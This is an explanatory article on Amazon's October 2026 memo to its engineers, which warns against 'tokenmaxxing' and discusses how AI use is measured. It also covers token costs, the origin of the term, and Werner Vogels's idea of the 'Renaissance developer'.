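# Amazon's October 2026 guideline for software engineers and its warning against "tokenmaxxing"

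## What are a role guideline, a token and tokenmaxxing?

On 27 October 2026, Amazon published a memo to its software engineers and their managers explaining a revised description of the engineer's role. In it, senior Amazon engineers urge their colleagues to adopt artificial intelligence (AI) but caution them against "tokenmaxxing", which means using as much AI as possible, often to look productive, whether or not the work needs it. In May, Amazon had already discontinued KiroRank, an employee-made ranking of staff by AI use, according to Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026).

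### Engineers, levels and role guidelines

Amazon calls its programmers software development engineers (SDEs) and the people who run their teams software development managers (SDMs). The company had over 35,000 software engineers in early 2022, according to *Inside Amazon's Engineering Culture* (Orosz, 2022), from Gergely Orosz's newsletter for the profession.

Writing code is only part of the job. Amazon's *SDE II Interview Prep*, a page for applicants to the middle grade, also lists designing and delivering features, documenting how the team's software works, training colleagues on it and helping to recruit new ones. According to Amazon's *SDM Interview Prep*, SDMs lead teams through the whole life of a piece of software and keep the work in line with business goals.

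Amazon ranks its engineers in numbered levels, and pay rises with each level. ShiftMag's *Inside the AWS Hierarchy* lists senior engineers, or SDE IIIs, at level 6, Principal Engineers at level 7 and Senior Principal Engineers at level 8. The lower levels differ mostly in the size of the problem an engineer works on. End of Line Blog's *Software engineer career levels*, written by a former senior engineer at Amazon, explains that at technology companies in general, entry-level engineers work on tasks, mid-level engineers on features and senior engineers on projects. On a large website, a task might be storing a customer's second email address in a database. The feature would be everything a customer needs to add and use that address. A project would be letting people log in with their Google, Microsoft or Apple accounts, which takes several engineers and the agreement of other teams.

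A role guideline is Amazon's internal description of what it expects of one role at one level. *What a L5 SDE is expected in Amazon*, written by an engineer there, explains the level 5 guideline by comparing the work to cooking dinner for one's parents. The cook plans the meal, prepares the ingredients, serves on time and washes up so that the parents don't have to. For an engineer, washing up means providing alarms, dashboards and written instructions for whoever has to keep the software running.

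The expectations for senior engineers are broader. According to Orosz in *What is a Senior Software Engineer at Wise and Amazon?*, they take on problems where the business need is clear but the technical strategy is not, and they balance speed against making software that others can maintain. He was most struck by the expectation that a team should be stronger for having the engineer but should not depend on that person to succeed. He also describes Amazon as unusual in telling people how to reach the next level. Its suggestions for a mid-level engineer include leading a complex project, mentoring, writing more clearly and fixing weaknesses in a system's architecture, and none of them is a count of output or tools used.

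That matters because Amazon promotes engineers who already work consistently at the next level, as London (2023) explains from his own case in *The Mystery of Amazon Promotions*. He waited about two years after he first felt ready. Reviewers rejected his first promotion document, the written case for moving him up, and he filled the gaps they had found before submitting a second. The former Amazon engineer at End of Line Blog warns that someone who ships more features than four junior colleagues combined can still fail to make senior because they haven't done enough design, planning and mentoring.

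It is harder to tell from outside how much the guidelines shape hiring. Applicants for the middle grade take an online test, then have four 55-minute interviews. Senior applicants have a phone screening and five interviews, according to Amazon's *System Design Interview Prep*. Both groups answer questions on coding, system design and the company's Leadership Principles. Amazon tells them that the most important thing an SDE does is write "scalable, robust, and well-tested code", which is broadly consistent with the guidelines, but it does not mention them.

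### Frugality, and Invent and Simplify

The Leadership Principles are sixteen short statements of how Amazon wants its people to work, and employees at every level use their language in arguments. The memo cites two of them. Frugality begins "Accomplish more with less", and Amazon adds that "there are no extra points for growing headcount, budget size, or fixed expense." Under Invent and Simplify, leaders should require invention from their teams and always look for ways to make things simpler.

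Each principle discourages a particular bad habit. Using tokens for show wastes money, which goes against Frugality. Rewarding engineers for lines of code encourages longer programs, which are seldom simpler.

### Tokens and what they cost

A language model reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens. One token is about three quarters of an English word, according to a rule of thumb in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Companies that sell access to models usually bill by the token, and they charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads.

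Conversation uses few tokens. A student who writes an essay with a chatbot and revises it several times might use 10,000, according to a New York Times column that The Star in Malaysia ran as *More! More! More! Tech workers max out their AI use* (2026). The columnist used a few million during a period of programming for four or five hours a day with Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the startup Mechanize, said a single agent running full time uses 700 million tokens a week.

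The gap comes largely from rereading. A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a software task in many steps, such as opening a file, changing it, running the tests, reading the errors and trying again. The model has no memory between steps, so the surrounding software resends the whole history at every step, including the instructions, the files opened so far, the test results and the model's earlier output. All of this counts as new input each time, and the history keeps growing.

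Suppose an agent starts with 8,000 tokens of instructions and each step adds 16,000 more, half written by the model and half from files and test results. The model reads 8,000 tokens at the first step, 24,000 at the second and 392,000 at the twenty-fifth. Over the 25 steps it reads 5 million tokens in total and writes 200,000. With these numbers, a run of *n* steps reads 8,000 × *n*² tokens, so doubling the run to 50 steps would quadruple the tokens read to 20 million.

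For example, Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, has a list price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*).

| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 5,000,000 | $8 | $40 |
| Writing | 200,000 | $40 | $8 |
| One run | 5,200,000 | | $48 |
| One run by each of 1,000 engineers | 5.2 billion | | $48,000 |

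If those engineers did this once a day, the bill would reach about $12 million over a year of 250 working days. The same run would have cost $60 with the previous version of the model, which was priced at $10 and $50 per million tokens.

These are full list prices, and the real bill could be much lower. Providers can store text that a model has already processed and charge far less when the model reads it again. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts this discount at 98%. *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the discounted price as $0.20 per million tokens, both from Anthropic directly and through Bedrock, the Amazon service that sells access to AI models. If the cache supplied every repeated token in the invented run, the same number of tokens would cost about $12 instead of $48, before Anthropic's separate charge for putting text into the cache. A token count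 is therefore only a rough guide even to spending, particularly since reading makes up so much of the count. In its own tests of the model, Artificial Analysis recorded 28.3 billion tokens read and 275 million written, about a hundred to one.

Amazon has built its own tools for such work. Kiro is its platform for developers who write software with AI, and KiroRank scored employees on their activity there, according to the Miami Herald. Employees use MeshClaw, another in-house product, to create agents that connect to workplace software and carry out tasks for them. In May, Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) reported that Amazon had widely deployed MeshClaw in recent weeks.

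### Inputs, throughput and outcomes

Suppose an Amazon team is trying to make a checkout page load faster. The number of tokens it uses in a week is an input metric, a count of what goes into the work. The number of code changes it completes is a throughput metric, a count of work completed. An outcome is a lasting effect on customers, the business or the team, such as fewer shoppers abandoning their orders a year later because the page is faster.

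Managers have an obvious reason to use counts of tokens and code changes, which can appear on a dashboard the same day. The effect on shoppers may take months to emerge, and by then a price cut or a holiday season may have obscured it. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) presents the new guideline as valuing the outcome, not the choice of tools. Terk Terkowitz, a vice president and Distinguished Engineer in Amazon's stores business, wrote the introduction to the published memo. But under another of Amazon's principles, Deliver Results, "leaders focus on the key inputs for their business", and it is difficult to decide whether tokens are one of them.

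### Where the word came from

"Tokenmaxxing" is one of many slang words ending in "-maxxing". Video game players used "min-maxing" to mean building up a character's strengths until its weaknesses no longer mattered. According to Merriam-Webster, online communities, mostly of young men, took up the suffix "-maxxing" in the mid-2010s. Their best-known coinage was "looksmaxxing", which means trying to make oneself as attractive as possible. The suffix then spread to almost any pursuit, seriously or as a joke, and Dictionary.com made "maxxing" its word of the year two days before Amazon's memo came out. *Dictionary.com’s 2026 Word of the Year Is…* (2026) dates the rise of "tokenmaxxing" to 2026, as companies began to give employees incentives to use AI.

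The practice is a little older than the name. The earliest token leaderboard that Orosz knows of, according to *The Pulse*, is one the e-commerce company Shopify built in 2025. By March 2026 the New York Times columnist was describing tokenmaxxing as an expensive new status game, with internal rankings at Meta and OpenAI. One OpenAI engineer had processed 210 billion tokens in a week, enough text to fill Wikipedia 33 times. The following month Orosz quoted a report by the technology publication The Information that Meta employees competed for the title of "Token Legend".

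Some people in the industry openly regarded all this as ambition. Shopify's head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, told Orosz in 2025 that the company celebrated its heaviest users if they were doing great work with AI, and that he wanted to see what someone who spent $1,000 a month was building. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes a claim by Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and had become five to ten times as productive. "It's like, this is easy money," Bosworth said. "Keep doing it. No limit."

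Others used the same word to mean padding their AI use. A fairly new software engineer at Microsoft, worried about job security, admitted to Orosz to tokenmaxxing so as not to look like someone who used too little AI. The engineer asked the AI questions that the documentation already answered, or had it prototype a feature that the engineer never meant to build and then threw the result away. The word reached Amazon in this sense too. In May 2026, employees there said that colleagues were using MeshClaw to automate unnecessary activity and so raise their token consumption, Ars Technica reported. By late July, The Philadelphia Inquirer was describing a backlash, as employers saw costs rise without a similar jump in productivity.

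Dictionary.com's short definition of tokenmaxxing, "using as much AI at work as possible", doesn't specify a motive, so it covers both Bosworth's star engineer and the nervous one at Microsoft. Both could also rank near the top by tokens used, and someone would have to look at what they had made with those tokens to tell them apart.

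## What does Amazon's memo tell engineers and managers?

Amazon's post of 27 October begins with a short introduction for the public, which Terk Terkowitz signs "-Terk". The memo itself follows and opens "Dear SDEs and SDMs".

Terkowitz explains in the introduction that engineering leaders from across the company revised the role guideline. They included Distinguished and Senior Principal Engineers, whose ranks are among the highest on Amazon's technical ladder. The memo uses "we" throughout and describes a deep debate among engineers of those two ranks. The leaders drew on observations of Amazon's most successful software development engineers (SDEs). This method has an obvious weakness, since less successful engineers may work in much the same way.

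The whole post carries the byline "Written by Terk Terkowitz", which is probably why several reports credit him with all of it. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, attributes the memo's sentences to him. EconoTimes' *Amazon Reorients AI Metrics Around Customer and Business Outcomes* (2026) names him as the writer of the revised guidance, and Neely (2026), in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, describes the memo as coming from him. He may well have helped write the memo, but the position it sets out belongs to a group.

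Terkowitz also hopes that Amazon's vision of the engineer's role can serve as a model for customers. Amazon sells those customers access to AI models, so it has a commercial interest in what the memo's readers conclude about AI.

### Why the guideline leaves good AI practice undefined

The memo opens with a question that came up during drafting, which was how much the guideline should focus on AI. Amazon had historically tried to keep particular technologies out of these documents because its businesses and its engineers' work vary so much. It kept to that through two decades of upheaval, as engineers moved their software to the cloud (computing power rented over the internet), split large programs into small ones that run separately (microservices), and adopted "serverless" systems, which run code without requiring engineers to manage the machines underneath.

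The memo concludes that AI is changing the work "both more quickly and more fundamentally" than any of these. Its writers are certain that AI will be at the centre of software engineering, whatever the best practices turn out to be.

Amazon chose not to fill the guideline with AI requirements. It reasoned that any definition of good practice written now would probably look "antiquated by this time next year", and that an outdated definition could slow the company down. Engineers who want promotion have a reason to follow whatever the guideline describes. If a guideline from a few years ago had praised engineers for accepting an AI tool's suggestions line by line, some might have kept doing so after coding agents could carry out whole tasks.

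The writers therefore focus on what they expect to stay the same, which is an engineer's impact on customers, the business and the team. In support, they cite a 2012 interview in which Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, told Werner Vogels that people often asked him what would change in the next five to ten years but very rarely what would not. Bezos thought the second question was more important.

A guideline of this kind should age well, but it gives an engineer little help in deciding whether to hand a particular task to a coding agent. The memo acknowledges that this approach made the guideline easier to write but probably left SDEs and SDMs wondering how they should use AI and how they should measure its use. Much of the memo tries to answer those two questions.

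The memo tells engineers who have not started using AI to learn it and apply it in their daily work as soon as possible, and those who already use it to keep looking for better methods. The memo says it is still early, but that people who don't take the time to learn risk being left behind. This instruction sets no quota, although Amazon separately aims for more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week, according to *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026).

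### The passage on measurement

On measurement, the memo starts from the principle that "it is best to measure, and be measured by, long-term outcomes". It says this is difficult because outcomes can arrive late, be hard to measure and get lost among other trends. Some of the most valuable work is barely visible. For example, when an engineer fixes a weakness before it causes an outage, there is no event to count.

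The writers admit that Amazon has therefore "in some cases" used other measures instead. They list two input metrics, token usage and adoption of AI tools, and two throughput metrics, code changes and reviews. The admission is significant because senior engineers are acknowledging that "we" used counts in place of results, which makes this the company's own practice, whereas Amazon could describe KiroRank as something its employees had made.

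The memo calls these metrics "deeply flawed", mainly because they are "disconnected from what matters", and warns against using a metric "as a target instead of a measure". A manager who checks token counts to see which teams have adopted a new tool is using them as a measure. If the manager tells every engineer to use ten million tokens a week, the count becomes a target, and the easiest way to reach it may be to run an agent on work nobody needs.

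The memo predicts that targets will raise costs and make software more complex, against the principles of Frugality and Invent and Simplify. To guard against this, it relies on the engineers' own "strong ownership and focus on delivering results". This appeal to good character comes only five months after Amazon had to discontinue KiroRank.

The next paragraph is more positive. The writers have found that input metrics "correlate well with the outputs that matter", and they expect this to continue for some time. They give two reasons, which Tilo quotes. Productivity and delivery are rising on the teams that have embraced AI the most, which the memo calls frontier teams. Meanwhile, the writers warn, people and teams that neither take up AI nor raise their output metrics "are falling behind".

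The memo concludes that it is "appropriate" to use these metrics, "with care and judgement", when thinking about one's career and an organisation's performance. It adds, in a line Osmonbekov quotes, that Amazon will in time "find better metrics and set smarter goals".

A metric can be disconnected from what matters and still correlate well with it. Students who visit the library more often may get better marks, so a school could reasonably use visits as a rough sign of who is studying. But a student who walks in and out ten times a day will learn nothing from it, and once the school rewards visits, some students will do that. Token counts can likewise correlate with useful work as long as people mostly use tokens for it.

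The claim is also narrower than it first appears, because the memo recommends judging work by long-term *outcomes* but reports a correlation between token use and *outputs*. Its explanation of the correlation mentions productivity, delivery and output metrics, none of which is the same as a lasting benefit to customers. If outcomes are as slow and as hard to isolate as the memo suggests, it would be difficult for anyone to have shown yet that token use correlates with them.

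Part of the explanation is also nearly circular. Suppose one team completes 40 code changes a month in both 2025 and 2026, while neighbouring teams go from 40 to 60. By that count, the team has fallen behind simply because its number did not rise, but its 40 changes might still have done more for customers than the other teams' 60.

### What to ask at the 10th and 90th percentiles

The memo's most practical advice to managers is to look closely at teams around the 10th and 90th percentiles of AI adoption. If a director ranks 100 teams from least to most AI use, about ten fall below the 10th percentile and about ten above the 90th. According to Tilo, managers should find out why teams around the 10th percentile are not using AI effectively, and check whether heavy use around the 90th is producing matching gains in delivery.

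*重磅｜亚马逊更新工程师标准，AI领导力也要升级* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the memo from the news portal Sina (新浪网), suggests that low AI use may come from a team's lack of skill, unsuitable tools, or limits imposed by the work itself. Each cause would need a different response, and high use can also have more than one explanation. The cases in this table are invented.

| AI adoption | What the manager finds | A sensible response |
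|---|---|---|
| Low | Nobody has had time to learn the tools | Set aside time and provide training |
| Low | The team tests its software on special equipment that a coding agent cannot operate | Record the problem and look for better tools |
| High | The team releases a third more features, with no more faults than before | Study its methods and share them |
| High | Token use has tripled, but releases have not increased | Look for waste, or for long projects that have yet to produce results |

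Adoption figures alone could not distinguish the two teams with low adoption from each other, or the two with high adoption. The memo supports its advice with a passage from Bezos's 2016 letter to shareholders. In 新浪网's summary, Bezos argued that good inventors and designers study many individual cases and don't rely only on survey averages. Likewise, a director who knew only the average, that 70% of engineers used AI each week, would learn nothing about the teams in the table.

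The question for heavy users is also the memo's main practical check on tokenmaxxing, because a team that uses tokens for show should have delivered little extra. But the check covers only delivery, so a team that quickly ships features nobody wants could pass it, even though the memo's principle is to judge work by long-term outcomes.

Percentiles are also limited because they only compare teams with one another. Some team will always be near the 10th percentile, even if every team at Amazon uses AI well, and the order would not change if they all doubled their use. A low percentile is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it is weak evidence about how well the team works.

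Reports differ on whom managers should compare. Tilo and 新浪网 say the advice is about teams, while Osmonbekov says managers compare the AI users on their teams. The first reading seems more likely. It is also gentler on individuals, because in a team of ten the 10th percentile is roughly one person, who would know the question was about them.

### When AI does not help

When engineers have tried AI and found that current tools do not benefit their work, the memo calls this "a finding, not a failing". They should write down why, share the explanation with their peers, bring it to their manager and "work to find solutions", according to the passage that Osmonbekov quotes. An engineer who can explain where AI does not yet help is showing the judgement the memo calls for.

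Amazon's advice makes it acceptable for engineers to report honestly instead of pretending. For example, someone in the position of the nervous engineer at Microsoft could say that looking things up in the documentation was quicker.

A useful report would have to be specific, however. Suppose an engineer maintains an old billing program, and a coding agent keeps breaking a rule that applies only to contracts from before 2015. Colleagues would learn very little from "AI doesn't work for billing." If the engineer wrote that the agent fails because nobody recorded the rule, a colleague could document it, and the next agent might succeed.

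The memo treats many of these findings as likely to be temporary. It refers to "current" tools and to places where AI does not "yet" help, and it asks the engineer to look for a solution. People may therefore choose not to use AI for a particular task for now if they can explain why, but they may not ignore the technology. Neely, who advises companies on technology, sees a tension between inviting such findings and warning that people who don't adopt AI are falling behind, because an engineer who reports a negative finding may also be among the low users whom managers are watching.

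### What managers have to do themselves

Managers who know AI only by reputation cannot judge such a report. The memo asks technical leaders and the heads of organisations to understand AI tools by "working with them hands-on rather than relying on what you hear". According to 新浪网, the memo says leaders should have used AI tools to complete production work, meaning work on software in real use, and should be able to describe one task where AI helped, one where it did not, and why they reached each judgement.

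Explaining a failure may be a better test of a manager's experience than describing a success, which almost anyone can do after watching a demonstration. To explain a failure, a manager usually has to have tried something difficult and looked closely at the result.

The memo also describes who tends to do well with AI. Managers who have had the most effect tend to make time for their own learning and protect time for their teams to learn, which the memo connects with another Leadership Principle, Learn and Be Curious. Engineers and software development managers (SDMs) who work close to the product and the business tend to use AI, including coding agents, more effectively. The memo says that some engineers and SDMs drifted away from customers as Amazon grew, and adds, "We want to reverse this trend." The goal is for engineers at every level to understand what customers need and where the product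 is going.

The link with customers is plausible, because a coding agent will build the wrong feature if someone asks for it, and a person who knows the customer is more likely to notice. The link also fits the "Renaissance Developer" of the introduction, Vogels's term for an engineer who combines AI tools with human judgement and knowledge of a field. But Amazon was observing its own staff, and well-run teams may both stay close to their customers and learn new tools quickly, without one causing the other.

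The memo ends with a promise to keep changing the SDE role as the effects of AI become clearer. EconoTimes notes that Amazon gave no date for the next update. Amazon expects concern for customers and a long-term focus on results to matter throughout these changes.

### What Amazon left out

The largest omission is the evidence for the correlation. EconoTimes points out that Amazon gave no figures for its frontier teams' gains, and "correlate well" could describe a close relationship or a loose one. To weigh the claim, readers would need to know how many teams Amazon compared and over what period, how it measured their outputs, and whether the teams did similar work.

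Other accounts of Amazon's frontier teams put more weight on how they organise their work. *How frontier teams are reinventing AI-native development*, an article on the website of HKU SPACE, a Hong Kong continuing-education school, describes them as treating AI adoption as "an engineering investment, not a tool rollout". *From AI-Assisted to AI-Native* (Liguori, 2026), a talk by an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, discusses a 50-team pilot that associated stronger gains in deployment with deliberate changes to how people worked. If reorganising the work produces the gains, heavy token use may be only a by-product.

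The memo also has no rule on pay, performance reviews or promotion. It describes input metrics as appropriate for engineers to use when thinking about their careers but, as Tilo notes, leaves open whether Amazon uses them in formal reviews or promotion decisions.

Amazon seems to have published the memo without the guideline it explains. Tech Times UK attributes the line about a finding and a failing to "the guideline", but it comes from the memo, as do the other passages that reports quote as new guidance. Outsiders can read Amazon's description of the guideline's priorities, but they can't check whether the guideline mentions AI or how its demands on mid-level and principal engineers differ.

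### Headlines that went further than the memo

Amazon reports in the memo that AI use and useful output tend to rise together. It objects to tokenmaxxing because of incentives and cost. Some news coverage, such as Slashdot's *Amazon Finds 'Tokenmaxxing' Lacks Productivity Gains* (2026), credited Amazon with nearly the opposite finding. The memo contains no such finding and no study of tokenmaxxers' productivity.

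Slashdot took its text from a more careful report, Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*, which presents the memo as advice and says near the beginning that Amazon is not backing away from AI. But the extract that Slashdot reproduces says the metrics become "deeply flawed" *when* they are disconnected from results. The memo makes the broader criticism that the metrics are flawed *because* they are disconnected from what matters, whether or not anyone turns them into targets.

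The headline of Moore (2026), *Amazon warns engineers just using more AI doesn't make them more productive*, is also too strong. The memo's writers would agree that using more AI does not guarantee better work, but they believe that the teams using it most are becoming more productive. Osmonbekov's headline is accurate because it says that more AI "doesn't necessarily mean" better work.

In the introduction, which he wrote for the public, Terkowitz denies that AI use defines the engineer's role or output. *Our most prolific engineers have demonstrated that neither the developer role nor* (Kobie, 2026) takes its headline from that sentence and mistakenly presents it as part of what Amazon tells its engineers. In the memo, engineers read that AI will be at the centre of their profession and that they should start learning it as soon as possible.

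Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook for an era when AI writes*, summarises the revision as emphasising customer results over the amount of AI that engineers use. That matches the memo's account of the new guideline, but readers could infer that the old one rewarded heavy use. Amazon had traditionally kept technologies out of its guidelines, so any pressure to use AI heavily more likely came from managers, dashboards and company targets.

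## What is a "Renaissance developer"?

Terkowitz's introduction to the memo places Amazon's engineers in "the era of the Renaissance Developer". The phrase comes from Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, who uses it for a programmer who knows one field deeply and several others reasonably well, and who answers for the software even when AI has written the code. *Tech predictions for 2026 and beyond* (All Things Distributed, 2025) includes "the dawn of the renaissance developer" among his five predictions for 2026. He developed the idea in a December 2025 keynote, *AWS re:Invent 2025* (Vogels, 2025), at the annual conference of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business.

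Vogels's model for the Renaissance developer is Leonardo da Vinci, who dissected bodies to understand muscles before he painted the Mona Lisa. Vogels also mentions Gutenberg, who started with a wine press but needed movable type and a new ink before he could print.

### The five qualities

Curiosity comes first in the keynote, and it includes a willingness to fail. Vogels compares programming to learning a foreign language, where people improve by trying to hold a conversation and letting someone correct their mistakes. He thinks developers similarly learn more about a system from failed builds and broken assumptions than from its documentation.

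The second quality is thinking in systems. His example is Yellowstone National Park, where the loss of the wolves let elk overgraze the valleys, trees disappeared and riverbanks eroded. When wolves returned, the vegetation recovered and the rivers changed course. Ecologists dispute how much of this the wolves caused, but the lesson for software doesn't depend on it. For example, an engineer might make an app retry every failed request three times. The retries seem harmless in normal use, but they add load when a server is already overloaded.

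As an example of communication, Vogels describes how Amazon sorted the parts of its shopping site into three tiers so that engineers and business managers could discuss what reliability was worth. The top tier contains search, browsing, the shopping cart, checkout and reviews, because the site doesn't work without them. He suggests they might need to be available 99.99% of the time, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year. Recommendations might need 99.9%, which allows almost nine hours, and features that are nice to have might need only 99%, which allows more than three and a half days. A manager without technical knowledge can choose between these levels once an engineer has estimated what each would cost.

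Vogels illustrates ownership, the fourth quality, with a story about Jeff Bezos. Bezos was sitting beside a customer service agent when she predicted that a caller would return a table, before the caller had explained anything. About 70% of those tables came back because a supplier packed them badly. Everyone at Amazon already wanted customers to receive undamaged tables, but nothing had changed. Bezos then gave agents a button that stopped sales of a faulty product and alerted the people responsible for fixing it. Vogels calls this a mechanism and contrasts it with good intentions.

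Lastly, Vogels wants developers to be polymaths, or at least "T-shaped", with deep knowledge of one subject and a broad understanding of others. He remembers his mentor Jim Gray, a database expert, walking into a server room in Baltimore and coming out 30 seconds later to say that the database layout was wrong. Gray could tell from the rattling of the disks. The anecdote is about depth, since he needed decades of work on databases to recognise the problem by sound. His breadth shows better in why he was there, which was to help astronomers organise a huge survey of the sky.

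### Compilers, the cloud and the end of programming

In All Things Distributed, Vogels reassures developers that, historically, "every simplification produced greater demand." Early programmers wrote in assembly language, which spells out a processor's instructions almost one by one. They heard that compilers, programs that translate more readable languages into those instructions, would make them redundant. Instead, he argues, compilers let far more people write software, and whole industries followed. In the 2000s, the engineers who ran companies' computers had similar fears about the cloud, but it created new projects, companies and engineering jobs.

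He is more cautious about individuals. In the keynote, he answers "maybe" to people who ask whether AI will take their job. He says AI won't make them obsolete if they evolve.

Two cases in which a profession grew don't prove that it always will. The comparison between AI and compilers is also weakest on the need to check their output. Vogels recalls that once compilers arrived, the assembly code they produced no longer mattered much. He doesn't say that about AI, and much of his keynote is about why people must check what it writes.

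The memo gives less weight to precedent, since it treats AI as a faster and deeper change than the cloud was. Orosz's newsletter, The Pragmatic Engineer, reported a consensus about the speed among experienced engineers at two industry gatherings in early 2026. Martin Fowler and Kent Beck, both well-known writers on programming, said they had seen nothing change so fast in more than 50 years in the industry. The change was uneven, though. At one of the events, Orosz met an engineer working on embedded software, which runs inside devices, who still wrote more code by hand than with AI agents.

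Amazon's hiring gives Vogels some support. In Platformer's interview *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*, Matt Garman, the head of AWS, discusses recruiting that many interns and junior employees. The figure would be more informative alongside the number of people who left the company.

### Specifications, reviews and who answers for the code

In the keynote, Vogels expects developers to write less code and review more of it. Developers who write a program themselves understand it by the time they finish. When AI generates the code immediately, they have to work to understand it afterwards, so software can move towards release before anyone knows quite what it does. AI also invents features that don't exist and proposes designs that don't suit the system. Vogels says that using it without paying close attention is gambling.

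One remedy is to write a specification, a description of what the software should and shouldn't do, before any code. Clare Liguori, who helped build Kiro, told the same audience that her team first had Kiro turn each request into tests, but tests alone couldn't capture everything developers wanted. The team then tried one long technical description of the whole system, which became unwieldy on real projects. They settled on three shorter documents for each new feature, covering its requirements, design and tasks.

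Liguori's example was a notification to tell users that an agent had finished or needed an answer. Kiro proposed building an entire notification system inside the agent's code. The team saw this in a design document before Kiro wrote any code, and realised that the project was bigger than they had expected. They changed the plan, built the notification system in the editor software underneath the agent, and connected the agent to it. Liguori estimated that the feature took about half as long as it would have by hand. Her estimate covers one feature, which nobody also built by hand for comparison.

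The other remedy is human review. Vogels asks teams to hold more code reviews, and he repeated the point in ITPro's *As a software developer, you naturally need to have a willingness*, an interview at a later AWS event in London. He added that some customers also ask a second model whether the first model's output is true.

The volume of AI-written code makes careful review difficult. At the London event, an engineer from Motorway, an online car marketplace, said the company was producing over a million lines of code a month with Kiro. If a careful reviewer can read 400 lines an hour, a million lines would take 2,500 hours, or a full month's work for about 16 people. A company producing that much has to review some code lightly or find other ways to check it. ITPro also cites a survey by the security company Aikido in which 69% of security leaders, engineers and developers had found serious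 flaws in AI-written code. That figure doesn't show how common such flaws are, or whether people working without AI make fewer.

"The work is yours," Vogels told the audience, "not that of the tools." In his view, a developer can't blame the tool in front of a regulator if AI-generated code breaks the rules for healthcare or finance.

### When nobody reads the code

Less than a year later, an AWS team released software that none of them had written or reviewed. AWS Emulator imitates AWS's services on a developer's own computer for testing applications. In *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator*, Goldberg (2026) describes starting with a short prompt that told Kiro to write tests, correct them until they passed against the real AWS, and then build an imitation that passed the same tests. After 15 minutes he had a passable copy of one service, and after a weekend he had a rough version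 of the rest. Turning that into a product took much longer, and most of the effort went into guardrails for the agents.

This goes against Vogels's advice on human review, but it supports what he says about specifications. The team had an unusually good specification because AWS publishes formal descriptions of its services, and the agents could compare their work with the services themselves. Most new products have no finished original to copy. Mistakes in a testing tool are also likely to do less damage than mistakes in a bank's payment system. Goldberg's team stopped reading the code but remained responsible for the result, since they still had to decide what counted as correct and when it was good enough to release.

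Other work at AWS also shifts more checking to machines. In *Project C2*, Marc Brooker (2026), a vice president and Distinguished Engineer at AWS, presents a technique that combines AI with mathematical logic to find one-in-a-million bugs. In his predictions for 2027, which Amazon (2026) summarises, Vogels says a company's own agents will attack its software hundreds or thousands of times before release and continue for as long as it runs. He expects this to leave security experts more time for problems that need human judgement.

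Vogels said the 2025 keynote would be his last at re:Invent. Garman's opening keynote at the 2026 conference focused on governing, observing and securing AI agents, according to *Trust and security top of mind* (Kelly, 2026). Vogels had treated such supervision mainly as a matter for developers and their colleagues.

### From an idea to a release in days

Small teams at Amazon now work quickly. For example, in November 2026 Bishop reported in GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that a little-known AWS team called Velocity Labs took less than a week to turn an idea for an open-source AI model into something the public could use.

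How impressive that is depends on where the team started, since adapting an existing model takes far less work than training one from scratch. Speed is also closer to a measure of throughput than of outcomes. By the memo's own standard, it matters more whether people still use the model a year later, and it is too early to know.

All Things Distributed's *A return to two-pizza culture* (2026) describes another fast project in more detail. An engineer named Thomas spent a night with Kiro building a prototype of what became Amazon Quick's desktop app. When he showed it to his team the next day, they first asked how to get it on their laptops and then how they could help. Within hours, different people had taken charge of the activity feed, the memory and other parts. Three engineers joined within a week, after a vice president gave his support. The team avoided growing too fast.

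AI made the first night's work possible, but the following weeks depended on colleagues who wanted the product and took responsibility for parts of it. The story fits Vogels's idea of ownership. However, companies choose which stories to publish, and they rarely write blog posts about prototypes that nobody wanted.

### What the memo keeps and what it adds

The memo keeps most of Vogels's picture. Both want engineers to go on learning, understand customers and use their own judgement about AI.

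Vogels relies on reviews of designs and code to control AI-assisted work. The memo adds supervision by managers, who may look at how much AI people use and are asked to investigate the teams that use it most and least.

The memo's approach to preventing tokenmaxxing has a weakness under Vogels's distinction between mechanisms and good intentions. It relies partly on engineers' strong sense of ownership, which is a good intention. The memo's advice to check whether the heaviest users are delivering more is closer to a mechanism, but only if managers check consistently.

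Measurement may also discourage the curiosity that Vogels puts first. Experiments are useful only if people can admit when one fails. Neely warns that when adoption figures shape careers, people share negative findings privately and leaders manage with filtered evidence.

### A job or an ideal?

A manager could look for signs of all five qualities. These are some possibilities, which come from neither Vogels nor the memo.

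| Quality | What a manager could look for |
|---|---|
| Curiosity | An experiment that failed, and what the engineer changed afterwards |
| Thinking in systems | A design that anticipates its effects on other teams' software |
| Communication | A specification that a colleague or a coding agent can build from |
| Ownership | Problems the engineer noticed and fixed after release |
| Breadth | A technical decision that takes account of cost or customers' habits |

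Managers would have to assess these by reading the design or talking to the people who used it, not from a dashboard, and they would need to know enough to judge what they found. Simpler measures would bring back the original problem. For example, Vogels advises his own engineers to spend an afternoon a week reading a paper or trying a new tool, according to Fortune (2026), but counting those afternoons would give managers another input metric.

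Vogels also doesn't define levels for these qualities. A new graduate and a Distinguished Engineer should both be curious, but they shouldn't get the same job or pay, so a role guideline has to describe how much of each quality each grade requires. He writes that the fundamentals of a great developer haven't changed, which makes the Renaissance developer sound much like a good developer of any period, with newer tools.

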